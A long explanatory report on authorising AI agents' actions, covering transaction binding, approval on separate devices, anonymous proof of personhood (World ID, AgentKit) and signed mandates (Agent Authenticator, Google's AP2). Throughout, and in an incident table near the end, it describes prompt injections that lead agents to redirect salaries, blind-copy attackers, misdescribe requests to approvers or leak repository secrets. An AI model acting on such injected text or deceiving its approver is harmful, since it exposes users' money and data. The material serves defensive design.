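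CIBA also allows a short message that appears on both devices, so that the person can see that the two belong together. But the agent's side supplies the message, so a compromised agent could write a misleading one. Asking people to compare the messages and tap "approve" would also resemble a login method that NIST no longer accepts, because people tend to approve without comparing. NIST now wants the person to copy a code from one device to the other.

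Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the agent's software send the details of an action as separate fields, including the account number. The provider could display those fields and copy them into the token, and the payroll system could check the token against the change. Kodathala and colleagues list the combination of this extension with CIBA among the earlier designs that tie an approval to specific details. Of the options these standards offer, that combination comes closest to what the salary change requires, as long as the provider shows the employee the actual fields and not the agent's description of them.

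### The approver must have authority

A colleague could approve the change to the employee's account with an AAL3 login and a signature over the exact account number. The signature would tie the approval to that exact change, but the approval should still be invalid because the colleague has no authority over the account. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) states the rule: "Approval cannot cure a lack of authority." The paper, written by executives of ChainIT, a company with identity and payment products, sets out the company's protocol for transactions by people, organisations and agents.

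The protocol records who in an organisation may approve what, up to what amount and until when, and checks this record at each transaction. A payroll manager who moved to another department last week would fail the check, even though her passkey still works and nobody doubts her identity.

In the paper's main example, a finance director can approve supplier payments up to $100,000, but any payment above $25,000 needs a second approver. She starts a $60,000 wire transfer to a long-standing supplier. Both approvers must approve the same hash, which covers the supplier's bank account and the amount. If someone changes the bank account after she has approved, as often happens when a fraudster impersonates a supplier, the hash changes and both must approve again.

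The director has also let an agent pay certain suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. If she approves one larger payment that the agent has prepared, those limits don't change. The protocol sets aside the money for each payment before making it. When two payments of $4,000 arrive together and only $5,000 of the monthly limit remains, one succeeds and the other fails. Without this step, both payments could pass the check and together exceed the limit.

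Blackburn and colleagues describe a design but report no tests of it. Still, their rule about authority is correct, and it fills a gap in simpler schemes, which assume that whoever receives the prompt is the right person. The protocol is stricter than NIST on biometrics because it calls for biometric approval whenever a payment exceeds the agent's limits, while an employer following NIST would also have to offer another method.

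### The display problem

The approver's phone signs a digest, or hash, of the request. Blackburn and colleagues describe this signature when they write that the approver approves "a digest, not a screen", but people can't read hashes. The employee will decide from the text in front of her, so her signature protects her only if that text faithfully describes the request behind the hash.

An ordinary passkey can't guarantee that the employee saw the exact change she approved, because the device signs the challenge without displaying it. If she approves the change on her laptop after an attacker has taken over both her agent and the laptop's browser, the browser could display account number 40718825 while her passkey signs a challenge computed from 40718826. The payroll system would accept the change because the web address is right, the signature is valid and the hash matches the stored request.

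Kodathala and colleagues examined this case with Tamarin, a program that checks security proofs. When the page misrepresents the request, the proof that the employee's key signed that exact hash still holds, but the proof that she approved the action fails. Binding could therefore leave a deceived employee worse off than an ordinary login would in a dispute over who bears the loss, because her employer would hold her valid signature over the fraudster's account number.

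Cryptocurrency users have faced this problem for years. They call it *blind signing* when someone approves a signature request without understanding it. According to *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), blind signing has become a major route for phishing and fraud, and a single uninformed signature can permanently give away a user's assets because blockchain transactions are irreversible.

An agent that writes the description the approver reads can mislead the approver without taking over the browser. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent blind-copies an attacker and leaves that recipient out of an otherwise accurate description. The remedy is to have trusted software generate the description from the stored request, so that it includes the extra recipient.

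They tested this remedy on simulated approvers, using a standard collection of attacks on agents. Against an approver that compared the description with the original task, 54% of the attacks succeeded when the agent wrote the description and 3% when the gateway wrote it. The gateway's version also included the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Against a simulated approver that believed the explanation, the success rate stayed at 54%, but removing the box reduced it to 5%. No people took part, so these figures indicate what an approver could have noticed, not whether people would read the description at all.

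*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes showing the request in the browser's own interface, outside the web page, so that a malicious page can't restyle it or push part of it out of view. The card also shows where each detail came from. If a page supplied an account number that the employee never mentioned, the card would show that the number came from that page. This protects her from a hostile web page, but not from an attacker who controls the browser.

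### Approving on a separate device

The usual defence against a compromised computer is to have the person approve the action on another device. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves that something of this kind is necessary. If all communication between a person and a service passes through a computer the agent controls, the agent can see whatever the person sees and send whatever they would send. It can therefore work out what their approval would look like and submit it without them. No protocol that accepts the person's genuine approvals can reject the forged ones.

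Kodathala and colleagues, by contrast, measured no benefit from a second device over a trustworthy confirmation on the agent's own computer. The two results are compatible because Kodathala's experiments never allowed the agent to tamper with the computer's display, so a second display had nothing to protect against. The value of a separate device depends on how likely the agent is to gain control of the computer, which neither paper estimates.

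A separate device also needs the right hardware. Breckenridge and colleagues compare common devices by whether an agent could fake the request on the screen and whether it could fake the human's response.

| Device | Screen the agent can't fake | Response the agent can't fake |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message or email | No | No |
| App that asks the user to tap "approve" | Yes | No |
| Security key with a button | No | Yes |
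| Bank card reader with its own screen and keypad | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware wallet for cryptocurrency, running a purpose-built app | Yes | Yes |
| Phone running the researchers' own app | Yes | Yes |

A security key is a standard way to reach AAL3, the highest level of authentication, because its private key never leaves the device and pressing its button demonstrates authentication intent. But the key has no screen, so the button press shows only that the employee agreed to something, and she has to trust her computer to tell her what it was. An employer could therefore require AAL3 for every change of account and still not give employees a trustworthy display of what they are approving.

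Phones are the practical choice, since most employees already carry one. The researchers' app, Countersign, shows the request and then requires a fingerprint or face scan. Secure hardware handles the scan, so other software can't imitate it. But the phone's operating system still draws the screen, and a modified one could show a false request. On Android, the service can ask Google to confirm that the operating system is unmodified each time the employee approves something. Apple offers no equivalent, so on an iPhone the service has to assume the operating system is unmodified.

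Android once had a stronger feature called Protected Confirmation. Secure hardware displayed the request and signed a hash of what it showed, which nearly solves the display problem. Google has deprecated the feature because few developers used it and it was costly to maintain. Hardware wallets can do something similar, but few employees own one, and the makers' existing apps don't support this kind of approval.

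A phone may not be separate from the agent, because some agents run on phones and operate other apps through accessibility tools, which can read the screen and tap buttons. Also, if the employee's passkey syncs between her phone and her laptop, a valid signature sent to the payroll system doesn't prove that she approved on the phone. The fake request could have appeared on the laptop where the agent works. A key that can't leave the phone avoids this problem, but if she loses the phone she must enrol again, and the new enrolment has to be as secure as the first.

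Even a screen that nobody can tamper with shows only the account number that the payroll system received. If the agent copied that number from a fraudster's email, the employee's phone will show the fraudster's number, and she has to notice that it isn't hers. She could check it against the number in her new bank's app. If she checks it against the email instead, the numbers will match and she won't discover the fraud that way.

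## The case for an anonymous approver: proof of personhood

A service may need to know that a person is behind an agent without needing that person's name. Suppose a search company gives each customer 100 free searches a month and worries that one customer will use 1,000 agents to collect 1,000 allowances. It could ask everyone for a passport, but it would then hold thousands of passport copies that thieves might steal, even though it only needs to check that nobody collects more than one allowance. Supporters of anonymous proof of personhood argue that many other decisions about agents also don't depend on who the person is.

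Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) gave the proposal its current form in *Personhood credentials*. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and MIT, built on work on anonymous credentials that began in the 1980s. They expected AI to make online deception more convincing and cheaper, and thought the usual defences would fail. AI can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Fraudsters can obtain phone numbers and email addresses in bulk. Fees are hardest on poorer users, and fraudsters can still profit after paying them. A selfie with a driver's licence gives the service more information than it needs, and AI can fake one.

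A personhood credential relies instead on AI's inability, as of 2024, to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. The issuer enrols people through a step that involves the physical world, such as an office visit or a check of a passport that the holder had to apply for in person. Nobody can then forge the credential unless AI learns to break the cryptography behind it.

The paper sets two main requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder uses a separate pseudonym at each service, so services can't use the credential to connect her accounts, even if they pool their records with the issuer's. Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, so that nobody has to depend on an organisation they distrust. One person could then hold a few credentials, but not thousands.

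### What a credential adds to an agent

A fraudster can openly label his agents as AI and still pretend that each one works for a different customer. Adler and colleagues imagine a marketplace with this problem, where agents post listings, negotiate prices and arrange meetings for their users. If users back their agents with personhood credentials, the marketplace can tell that a real person is behind each agent and which agents share a principal. A seller couldn't send ten agents to bid up the price of his own bicycle, because all ten would have the same pseudonym.

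If an agent causes harm and its principal does nothing about it, the marketplace can hold her accountable without learning who she is. It can suspend her, and she can't open another account, as she could if signing up required only a new email address.

Adler and colleagues think credentials could work even if they are voluntary. Principals with nothing to hide would want to show that a real person is behind their agents, so services would come to distrust agents without a credential. Economists make the same argument about sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. The argument is weaker here because the credential proves only that a principal exists. The service will have to learn whether she is trustworthy from her record there, and some people will have innocent reasons for lacking a credential.

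How well suspension deters people depends on what they stand to lose. Someone who cheats a company out of a few dollars' worth of searches risks losing a service he uses every month, while someone who steals a $4,200 salary risks losing only access to a payroll system he never needed again.

### A different pseudonym at every service

Suppose the employee from the salary example enrols with an issuer. Her phone generates a long random secret, computes a public entry from it, and sends only the entry. The issuer checks that she hasn't enrolled before and adds the entry to a list. It can mark her passport number as used without recording which entry is hers. It should also not store the enrolment time with the entry, since the time alone might identify her.

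When she uses a service, her phone hashes the secret together with the service's name. With made-up results, cut to four characters, two of her pseudonyms might be:

```
SHA-256(secret, "search.example")  =  4c1e...
SHA-256(secret, "market.example")  =  b70a...
```

The search company sees 4c1e every time she or one of her agents arrives, so it can count her searches, but it can't work backward from 4c1e to her secret. If it compares records with the marketplace, neither will find the other's pseudonym for her in its own records. Cryptographers call a value like 4c1e a nullifier, and designers of digital cash used the same idea to stop people from spending a coin twice.

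If she runs 50 agents, they share one allowance of 100 searches, whereas 50 email accounts would have given them 5,000. If the company accepts credentials from three issuers, she could enrol with all three and get 300 searches, which is more than her share but still limited.

The cryptography protects only the credential. A website may still recognise the approver's browser, and if she gives two services the same email address, they can use it to match her accounts.

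### Proving membership without revealing which member

She could try to cheat by sending a random pseudonym with each request, so the search company needs proof that her secret belongs to an entry on the issuer's list and that 4c1e came from that secret. If she revealed the secret or the entry, the company could track her. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

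Small numbers can show how this is possible. Suppose everyone works with powers of 2 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The employee's secret is 7. Since 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13, her public entry is 13. The list has one other entry, 12, which belongs to a stranger. With numbers this small, anyone could find her secret by trying every possibility, but nobody knows a practical way to find it when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

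Her phone prepares one half of the proof for each entry. It doesn't have the stranger's secret, so it makes up that half by picking a challenge of 5 and an answer of 10, then working backward to the opening number that fits them, 16. For her own half, it picks a random power, 6. 2⁶ leaves a remainder of 18, which becomes her opening number.

The phone sends both opening numbers, and the company replies with a random number, 9. The two challenges must add up to the company's number, and the stranger's challenge is already 5, so hers has to be 4. Her answer is the random power plus the challenge times her secret, or 6 + 4 × 7 = 34. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so the phone subtracts 33 and sends 1.

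| | Her half | The stranger's half |
|---|---|---|
| Public entry | 13 | 12 |
| Opening number | 18 | 16 |
| Challenge | 4 | 5 |
| Answer | 1 | 10 |
| Remainder of 2 to the power of the answer | 2 | 12 |
| Remainder of opening number × entry to the power of the challenge | 2 | 12 |

The last two rows agree in both halves, so the company accepts the proof. It can't tell which half the phone invented. But the phone could choose only one of the challenges freely, so the other half required a real secret. Someone without a secret would have to guess the company's number before it arrived. The chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 11 here, and practically zero with numbers of realistic size.

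Ring signatures, one of the tools Adler and colleagues suggest, do the same for a longer list of members. A complete system would also have to prove that 4c1e came from the same secret, and general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs can prove both statements together.

### Ways to enrol

The mathematics can't tell whether the person who joined the list was already on it. The issuer has to establish that when people enrol.

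| Method | How the issuer catches a second application | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government records | The same passport or tax number appears twice | Uses checks that governments have already made | About 850 million people have no official identity document |
| In-person gatherings | Everyone attends at the same time, so nobody can be counted at two of them | Needs no documents | People have to travel at a fixed time |
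| Social graph | Existing members vouch for applicants, and the issuer looks for suspicious overlaps | Gives good evidence that someone exists | Separate groups of friends may vouch for the same person |
| Iris scan | The new scan matches an earlier one | Nearly everyone can enrol | People have to trust the scanner and whoever handles the data |

Issuers can combine these methods. Adler and colleagues mention using in-person gatherings, known as pseudonym parties, to find the first trusted members of a social graph, who can then vouch for others.

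Anonymous approval can be similar to named approval when the credential relies on government records. An issuer could check the employee's passport in the same way as a provider working to NIST's IAL2, then give her a credential that hides her name from every service she visits. Supporters of the two approaches would then disagree only about what the relying party should learn.

Anonymity makes lost credentials harder to deal with. If the employee loses her phone, the issuer can't cancel her entry without knowing which one is hers. It could keep an encrypted link between people and entries, though this would weaken privacy somewhat. It could also make every credential expire after a few months, so that a stolen one soon stops working and she doesn't have to wait long for another.

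### World ID and AgentKit

World, formerly Worldcoin, offers a credential based on iris scans called World ID. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, co-founded the project, and the company Tools for Humanity builds its technology. To enrol, a person looks into an Orb, a football-sized device that turns their iris pattern into an encrypted code. World has struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), and regulators in several countries have investigated it. The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents* reported that World is winding down growth driven by its cryptocurrency and hopes to sell verification to businesses. Agents give it a new market, so World has as much commercial interest in anonymous approval as the identity firms have in named approval.

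In March 2026, World released a test version of AgentKit, a toolkit that lets verified people delegate their World ID to agents (PYMNTS, *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers*). AgentKit works with x402, a protocol for payments by agents. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, developed x402 with the internet company Cloudflare (The Defiant, *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). A website that uses x402 can request proof that a human is behind the agent, either alongside a small payment or instead of one (The Paypers, *Tools for Humanity's AgentKit verifies humans in AI commerce*).

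Exa runs a search engine that agents can use, and its *World AgentKit* describes the process in detail. If the employee wanted free searches for her agent, the process would go as follows.

1. She registers the agent's wallet, a pair of keys of the kind that cryptocurrency users have. She approves the registration in World's app, and a public registry called AgentBook records that a verified human is behind the wallet. She does this once.
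2. The agent asks Exa for a search. Exa's server replies with a price and a challenge that includes a random value.
3. The agent signs the challenge with the wallet's private key.
4. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous number for the human, called a humanId.
5. If that human has free requests left this month, Exa runs the search. Otherwise the agent has to pay.

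Each human gets 100 free requests a month for searches and 100 for fetching page contents, however many agents they have. Other websites can make different offers. World's instructions for agents, as copied on the software directory SkillsMP, describe three: free access for every agent with a human behind it, a free trial, and a discount. Another copy, skills.sh's *agentkit-x402* (2026), directs agents to try the proof before paying for anything.

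World also demonstrated the per-person limit by offering 500 hats, one per verified human. Agents found the online shop, applied a discount and placed the orders. Buyers in four countries claimed all 500, and creating another agent did not make anyone eligible for a second hat, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*.

For these purposes, AgentKit does what Adler and colleagues wanted an agent's credential to do. It also follows their advice on fairness, to offer extra benefits to people with credentials and leave the basic service open to everyone. An agent without a proof can still use Exa by paying.

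AgentKit is less convincing on unlinkability. Exa identifies the employee's agent by its wallet address. If the agent uses the same wallet at another service, the two services can compare addresses and see that they have the same customer. The employee could register a separate wallet for each service, but that would help only if AgentBook also gave each service a different humanId, and Exa's instructions don't cover this. The hashed pseudonyms in Adler and colleagues' proposal were meant to prevent such comparisons. According to an April 2026 release from World, single-use nullifiers have strengthened the privacy of World ID itself, but a reused wallet can still link an agent's visits.

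### What delegation leaves out

An AgentBook registration, as Exa describes it, connects a wallet to an anonymous human and sets no limits on the agent's actions. Tools for Humanity's chief product officer compared AgentKit to giving someone power of attorney, but a power of attorney normally goes further by naming the person who grants it and describing what the other party may do.

The registration also shows little about what the human is doing now. Browserbase, which rents out web browsers that agents can control, offers a better browser to agents that pay through x402 and prove they have a human behind them. According to its instructions, once a wallet is in AgentBook, "any agent signing with this wallet's private key can prove human backing." The proof would look the same if the employee were asleep or a thief had copied the key. Browserbase checks the proof only when a session begins.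 Bot-protection services recognise the browser, but the websites the agent then visits don't receive the proof.

This is acceptable for counting free searches, where it matters little whether the employee knows about each one. For sensitive actions, World offers a different tool. Developers who use software from Vercel, a web hosting company, can pause an agent at a chosen step until a human verifies themselves, and keep a record of the check. In its release, World calls this a provable record that a human took part when it mattered most.

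A fresh check of this kind shows that a human is present, but the payroll system must also verify what the human agreed to. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean*, argues that biometric checks on agents have to establish presence and also link a deliberate approval to a specific action. This transaction binding also works for an anonymous approver, because a ring signature can cover any message. The employee could sign the exact account number and prove only that some enrolled person had signed it. As with a named approver, the employee would need a screen that the agent can't tamper with.

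### Banks and video calls

On 18 October 2026, World announced World ID for banking and finance, which it called its "first industry-specific push", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026). The package combines World's app, AgentKit and a face check for Zoom calls, and is meant for both banks' internal systems and their dealings with customers, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026). Jeff John Roberts reported in Nusca's Fortune newsletter *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026) that the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are among the companies adopting the technology. Financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices so employees can enrol at work.

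The Zoom check is stricter than AgentKit because the person has to be present. It compares three images: the one the Orb took at enrolment, a new selfie from the participant's own device, and the video that everyone else on the call can see. If all three match, a badge appears beside the participant. A fraudster using a deepfake of a company's finance director should fail because his selfie wouldn't match the face on the screen. Companies can decide which calls are sensitive enough to need the check.

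World's release claims that a match confirms the participant is the verified human "who is expected", and Roberts writes in Nusca's newsletter that the badge shows people are who they claim to be. The three images can't establish that on their own, because none of them contains a name. A thief could enrol honestly at an Orb, join a call with human resources under an employee's name, and show his own face, and all three images would match. Someone who knows the employee would spot him, but in a company with 10,000 staff the person on the call may never have met her. The employer would need to link her World ID to her personnel record beforehand, or compare the face on the screen with the photo on her company ID.

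By then, she has little anonymity left. Her employer knows her name and can see her face, although it doesn't have to share either with World or anyone else. So the product most useful to a bank is closer to named approval than World's usual description of a private proof of humanity suggests.

bobsguide's *World Tackles AI Impersonation in Banking with World ID Launch at Money20/20* (2026) describes the package as protection against unauthorised transactions by agents, among other threats. Proof of personhood can't provide that by itself, because it doesn't show that anyone authorised anything.

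### Personhood and the $4,200 salary

Proof of personhood would help most against large-scale theft. Suppose a thief has stolen the logins of 1,000 employees at companies that use the same payroll supplier, and his agents try to redirect every salary in one night. If each salary payment is $4,200, he could take $4.2 million on the next payday. If the supplier required proof of personhood for each change, and allowed one person to change only one employee's account, he could take only $4,200. To take more, he would have to buy or borrow other people's personhood credentials. The supplier would have to exempt payroll managers, who change many accounts as part of their job, but it already knows who they are.

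The same rule does not protect an employee whose salary a thief chooses to steal, because that theft takes only one request from one human. A payroll system has to establish that the person requesting the change is the employee who earned the money.

It could do so by recording her pseudonym on the day she is hired. The thief's own credential would produce a different pseudonym, so the payroll system would reject his request. But her passkey already shows that the same person has returned, so the pseudonym would add little for her employer. She would gain some privacy, because the issuer wouldn't learn where she works.

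Even a recorded pseudonym wouldn't help if she had delegated her proof to an agent and the agent took a fraudster's account number from an email containing a prompt injection. The proof would be valid and belong to the right person, but she wouldn't have agreed to the change. Transaction binding would give her a chance to notice, and it works equally well with her passkey.

### Where a name is unnecessary

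Anonymous proof of personhood suits services that are mainly concerned about large numbers of fake customers and can punish misuse by withdrawing access. It could be used for free trials, ticket sales and limits on how often agents may use a service. The identity company Okta is planning a product called Human Principal that would let services set such limits per human, with World ID as one way to prove that a human is behind an agent. Anonymous proof also suits online forums, particularly for people who would be in danger if their government could connect their posts to their names.

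Software publishing is a harder case. Many programmers publish under pseudonyms, and a site that distributes their work mostly needs to know that the person approving a new version also published the previous one, which a passkey can show. A personhood credential would also make it harder for one attacker to pose as several independent volunteers and win a project's trust, a danger Adler and colleagues raise in connection with agents. The credential wouldn't stop an attacker who spent two years building a good reputation under a single pseudonym, and suspending him after he published malicious code would be too late.

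A relying party needs more than proof of personhood when the action affects something that belongs to a particular person, such as the salary. It may also need a legal name when someone has to repay a loss, because suspending a pseudonym doesn't recover the $4,200. Adler and colleagues accept that a website will sometimes have to verify an agent's specific principal, and that a victim can't sue a principal whom nobody can identify.

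## The case for permission signed in advance

An agent can act much faster than a person can approve. South, in the OpenID Foundation's white paper, gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. Within seconds, the agent may make hundreds of requests to pause campaigns, adjust bids and transfer funds. If she had to approve each one, by name or anonymously, she would either hold up the work or start approving requests without reading them.

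Supporters of advance permission would instead verify her carefully once and have her sign a mandate that limits what the agent may do. A budget and a list of campaigns might be enough in her case. The agent would then interrupt her only for decisions she had reserved for herself.

### Acting for someone without posing as them

Many agents now impersonate their users, for example by logging in with an employee's password or reusing her token. The white paper's main proposal is to replace impersonation with delegated authority, in which the agent has its own identity and proves that it is acting for the user.

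The usual method is an on-behalf-of token. As Otsuka and colleagues describe it, the agent presents its own credential and the employee's token to the login provider and receives a new token with separate fields for her and the agent. The payroll log can then record that her agent changed the account on her behalf. They warn that without this addition to OAuth, developers are left to let agents replay the user's token or to give them permanent keys that allow far too much.

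Naming the agent doesn't limit what it can do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a further token to set limits. The employee's login produces an ordinary ID token, and a second token describes her agent. She then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and can specify the agent's limits, when they expire and how to cancel them. A service checks all three tokens before it gives the agent access.

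The first identity check matters more for a mandate than for a single approval. A thief who breaks into the employee's account can make only one change with a single approval, but he can keep using a signed mandate until it expires or someone cancels it. South and colleagues don't specify how strong that check must be, since a delegation can rest on an email account, a work account or a stronger digital identity. An employer that wanted to rely on one strong check would have to set its own standard, perhaps IAL2 proofing and a phishing-resistant login before anyone signs.

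### From a request to a rule

A bank can't enforce the instruction "Pay my usual bills" because "usual" could mean many things. South and colleagues consider plain language too imprecise to serve as a security control on its own. They want ordinary software to enforce exact rules about resources such as named accounts, folders and databases. Even if a malicious email misleads the agent, the agent can't open a folder that the rules forbid.

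Plain language would still be a convenient way to draft the rules. In one of the paper's examples, a user lets an agent work on the folders for "projectAlpha" but not on financial folders. A language model turns this instruction into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the user then corrects and approves.

The translation can also introduce errors. The user may overlook a mistake in a long list, and an injected instruction could cause the model to widen the rules before she sees them. This is a good reason to keep mandates short.

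### A mandate for household bills

Suppose the employee from the salary example wants her agent to pay known bills up to $300 but to ask her before changing her salary account. She could sign the mandate below. Most of its fields come from *Agent Authenticator*, and its payment limits resemble those in a protocol from Google.

| Field | What the mandate says | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | The employee, who signs with her passkey | Someone else granting the permission |
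| Agent key | The public key of her household agent | Another program using a copy of the mandate |
| Key protection | Secure hardware or better | A thief copying the agent's private key |
| Services | Her bank and her employer's payroll system | Use of the mandate anywhere else |
| Allowed without asking | Paying her electricity, water and phone companies, at listed bank accounts and with her customer numbers | Payments to anyone else |
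| Amount | $300 per bill, one bill per company each month, $600 a month in total | Large payments, or many small ones |
| Must ask first | Changing her salary account, or paying a listed company beyond these limits | Sensitive or unusual actions without her knowledge |
| Passing authority to another agent | Not allowed | Use by agents she didn't choose |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027 | Permission that outlasts her need for it |

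In December, the bills are $180, $60 and $70, and the agent pays all three without contacting her. In January, the electricity bill is $340, so the agent has to ask for her approval. If the agent tries to pay anyone else, even $5, the bank refuses, because the mandate doesn't allow that payment even with her approval.

The list of companies protects her better than the $300 limit. In the invoice fraud RUSI described, the fraudster needed only to stay below the agent's £1,000 limit and supply new bank details. The employee's bank would compare the account number with the one she signed for. If the water company really changed banks, she would have to sign a new mandate.

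The customer numbers matter for a similar reason. Without them, an injected email could make the agent pay the fraudster's electricity bill. The payment would go to a listed company and could be below $300, so the bank would have no reason to object.

The mandate only lets the agent request a change to her salary account. The payroll system would then prompt her to sign the exact account number on her phone. She might change this account once in several years, so signing is little trouble. For the bills, one signature replaces up to nine approvals over three months.

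### How the Agent Authenticator would enforce it

*Agent Authenticator* (November 2026), by the independent researcher Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, gives an unusually specific design for software that would hold an agent to such a mandate. Ganesan has not built a full version, reports no measurements, and analyzes the design's security only informally.

The employee's phone holds the passkey that signs mandates. The authenticator, a background program separate from the agent, keeps the other private keys in secure hardware. One identifies the authenticator, another signs its log, and there is a separate key for each service an agent uses, so the key for the bank doesn't work at the payroll system. The language model holds no keys and can only request actions.

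The model also cannot choose which website a signature is for. The agent's runtime, the program that launches the agent and controls its network connections, reads the address from the live connection. Suppose a fraudster uses an injected email to tell the agent that the payroll system has moved to a fake website. If the model could supply the address, it could connect to the fake site and request a signature for the real one. Instead, the runtime supplies the fake site's address, for which the authenticator has no key. Browsers protect people's passkeys in the same way.

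Each signature carries two flags. The *mb* flag means that the agent is acting within its mandate, and the *ha* flag means that a human approved this specific action. The bank would need only *mb* for the $180 electricity bill. The payroll system would need both flags for the salary change, along with the employee's own signature over the details.

The services can check more than the flags. Before accepting a request, the payroll system checks the signature and confirms that the mandate is the one it has on file, is still valid and permits the action. It also checks that a counter in the agent's signatures has gone up since the last request. If it hasn't, someone may have copied the key, so the system cancels it.

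The paper rates the protection of the agent's keys on a scale from AL0 to AL3:

- AL0 means that ordinary software holds the keys.
- AL1 covers keys in a system keystore without hardware isolation, and cloud identities with no stronger protection.
- AL2 means that dedicated secure hardware holds the keys, as on many laptops and phones, but other software on the machine could still interfere with the agent.
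- AL3 means that secure hardware also isolates the agent's code, which is possible on some cloud servers.

The names are easy to confuse with NIST's IAL3 and AAL3, but the scale doesn't measure how well a human's identity has been verified. An agent could sign at AL3 under a mandate from someone whose passport nobody had checked. Ganesan requires a named human behind every credential but sets no standard for verifying that person's identity.

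### Five incidents

Ganesan compared the design with five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials. Developers keep code in repositories, propose changes to it in pull requests and publish finished software as packages.

| Incident | What happened | Expected result with the authenticator |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub prompt injection (2025) | A malicious message in a public repository led an agent to publish the contents of private ones | Contained, because the mandate limits the agent to named repositories |
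| Comment and Control (2026) | A pull request's title hijacked several coding agents, which leaked a repository's secrets | Blocked, because the agent's environment contains no secrets |
| Coding-agent exploits (2025–2026) | Crafted file settings and branch names bypassed safeguards and stole tokens | Contained, because the checks run outside the agent |
| Nx "s1ngularity" (2025) | Malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines | Blocked, because the disk holds no credentials to collect |
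| Shai-Hulud worm (2025–2026) | A worm stole publishing tokens and spread through its victims' packages | Blocked, because publishing needs human approval and stolen keys don't work elsewhere |

These results are Ganesan's judgments, and some are optimistic. In the GitHub incident, the same leak could still happen if the developer's mandate named both a private and a public repository, because the agent would have permission to read the private one and write to the public one. The worm would stop only if developers refused to approve the infected versions. A developer expecting to publish an update might approve one, since a prompt that names the package doesn't reveal malicious code inside it.

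The claim about credentials on disk also assumes that developers have moved every service to the new system, which they are far from doing. Ganesan cites a survey of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to outside tools. It found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

The strongest case for the design is that a hijacked agent can't switch off limits that another program enforces. This works only if the two programs are well separated. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't reliably prove which program asked for a signature, and that an attacker with administrator access could defeat the check.

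### Shopping while the user is away

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies mandates to purchases. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. If the user is available at checkout, she can approve the finished purchase directly. If not, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets her approve the limits beforehand:

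1. The agent drafts two open mandates, so called because they don't yet refer to a particular purchase. A checkout mandate lists acceptable tickets and sellers, and a payment mandate sets the $1,000 limit. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. A trusted screen, run by ordinary code without a language model, shows her both mandates. She confirms them, perhaps with a fingerprint.
3. When the tickets go on sale, the seller sends the agent a signed description of the order.
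4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that order, with a hash that ties them to the seller's description.
5. Her digital wallet checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment token. The seller checks the tickets against her list.
6. The payment processor and the seller return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

South's white paper describes an earlier version, with an "intent mandate" for the instructions and a "cart mandate" for the purchase.

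AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent might buy poor seats, but it shouldn't be able to spend $1,500 or buy from an unlisted seller. "Close to the main stage" is harder to enforce because the checkout mandate's limits so far cover only sellers and lists of items. Someone must either turn the phrase into a list of acceptable tickets or leave the choice to the agent.

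The available payment limits fit the household mandate well. They include permitted payees, an amount range, a total budget, a payment frequency and a range of dates. But AP2 defines no mandate for changing a salary account. Others may add new mandate types, and a payroll supplier would have to add one for this.

Three details weaken the protection:

- In one version of the protocol, the company that provides the agent signs the mandate after the user consents. The seller then has the company's word that she agreed, and no signature of her own.
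- A hijacked agent might use one mandate for several purchases. AP2 makes the shopping agent itself responsible for avoiding this. Wallets and payment networks may reject the duplicates, but they don't have to. Blackburn and colleagues' protocol, which sets money aside before each payment, is stricter.
- The documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but then gives 100.50 as an example. In cents, a $300 limit is 30000, which software expecting dollars would read as $30,000.

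Developers can try AP2, but the project's sample agents use mock payment providers and move no real money. The 25 August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) lets merchants declare support for AP2's mandates. This is a step towards ordinary use, but it doesn't show that customers are delegating purchases. In its documentation, Google still places fully delegated shopping in the near future.

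### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

AP2 mainly specifies how an agent obtains permission and how others check it. Mastercard worked with Google on a companion called Verifiable Intent, which creates a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. According to the FIDO Alliance, the record combines the user's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. The user must complete a biometric step before the agent can buy anything.

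For the concert tickets, AP2's mandates would let the seller and the wallet check that the order was within her limits. Verifiable Intent would give her, the seller and the card issuer a common record to consult if she later disputed the charge. AP2's mandates and receipts are also evidence, so the clearer difference is that Verifiable Intent includes a verified identity and thus combines named approval with advance permission.

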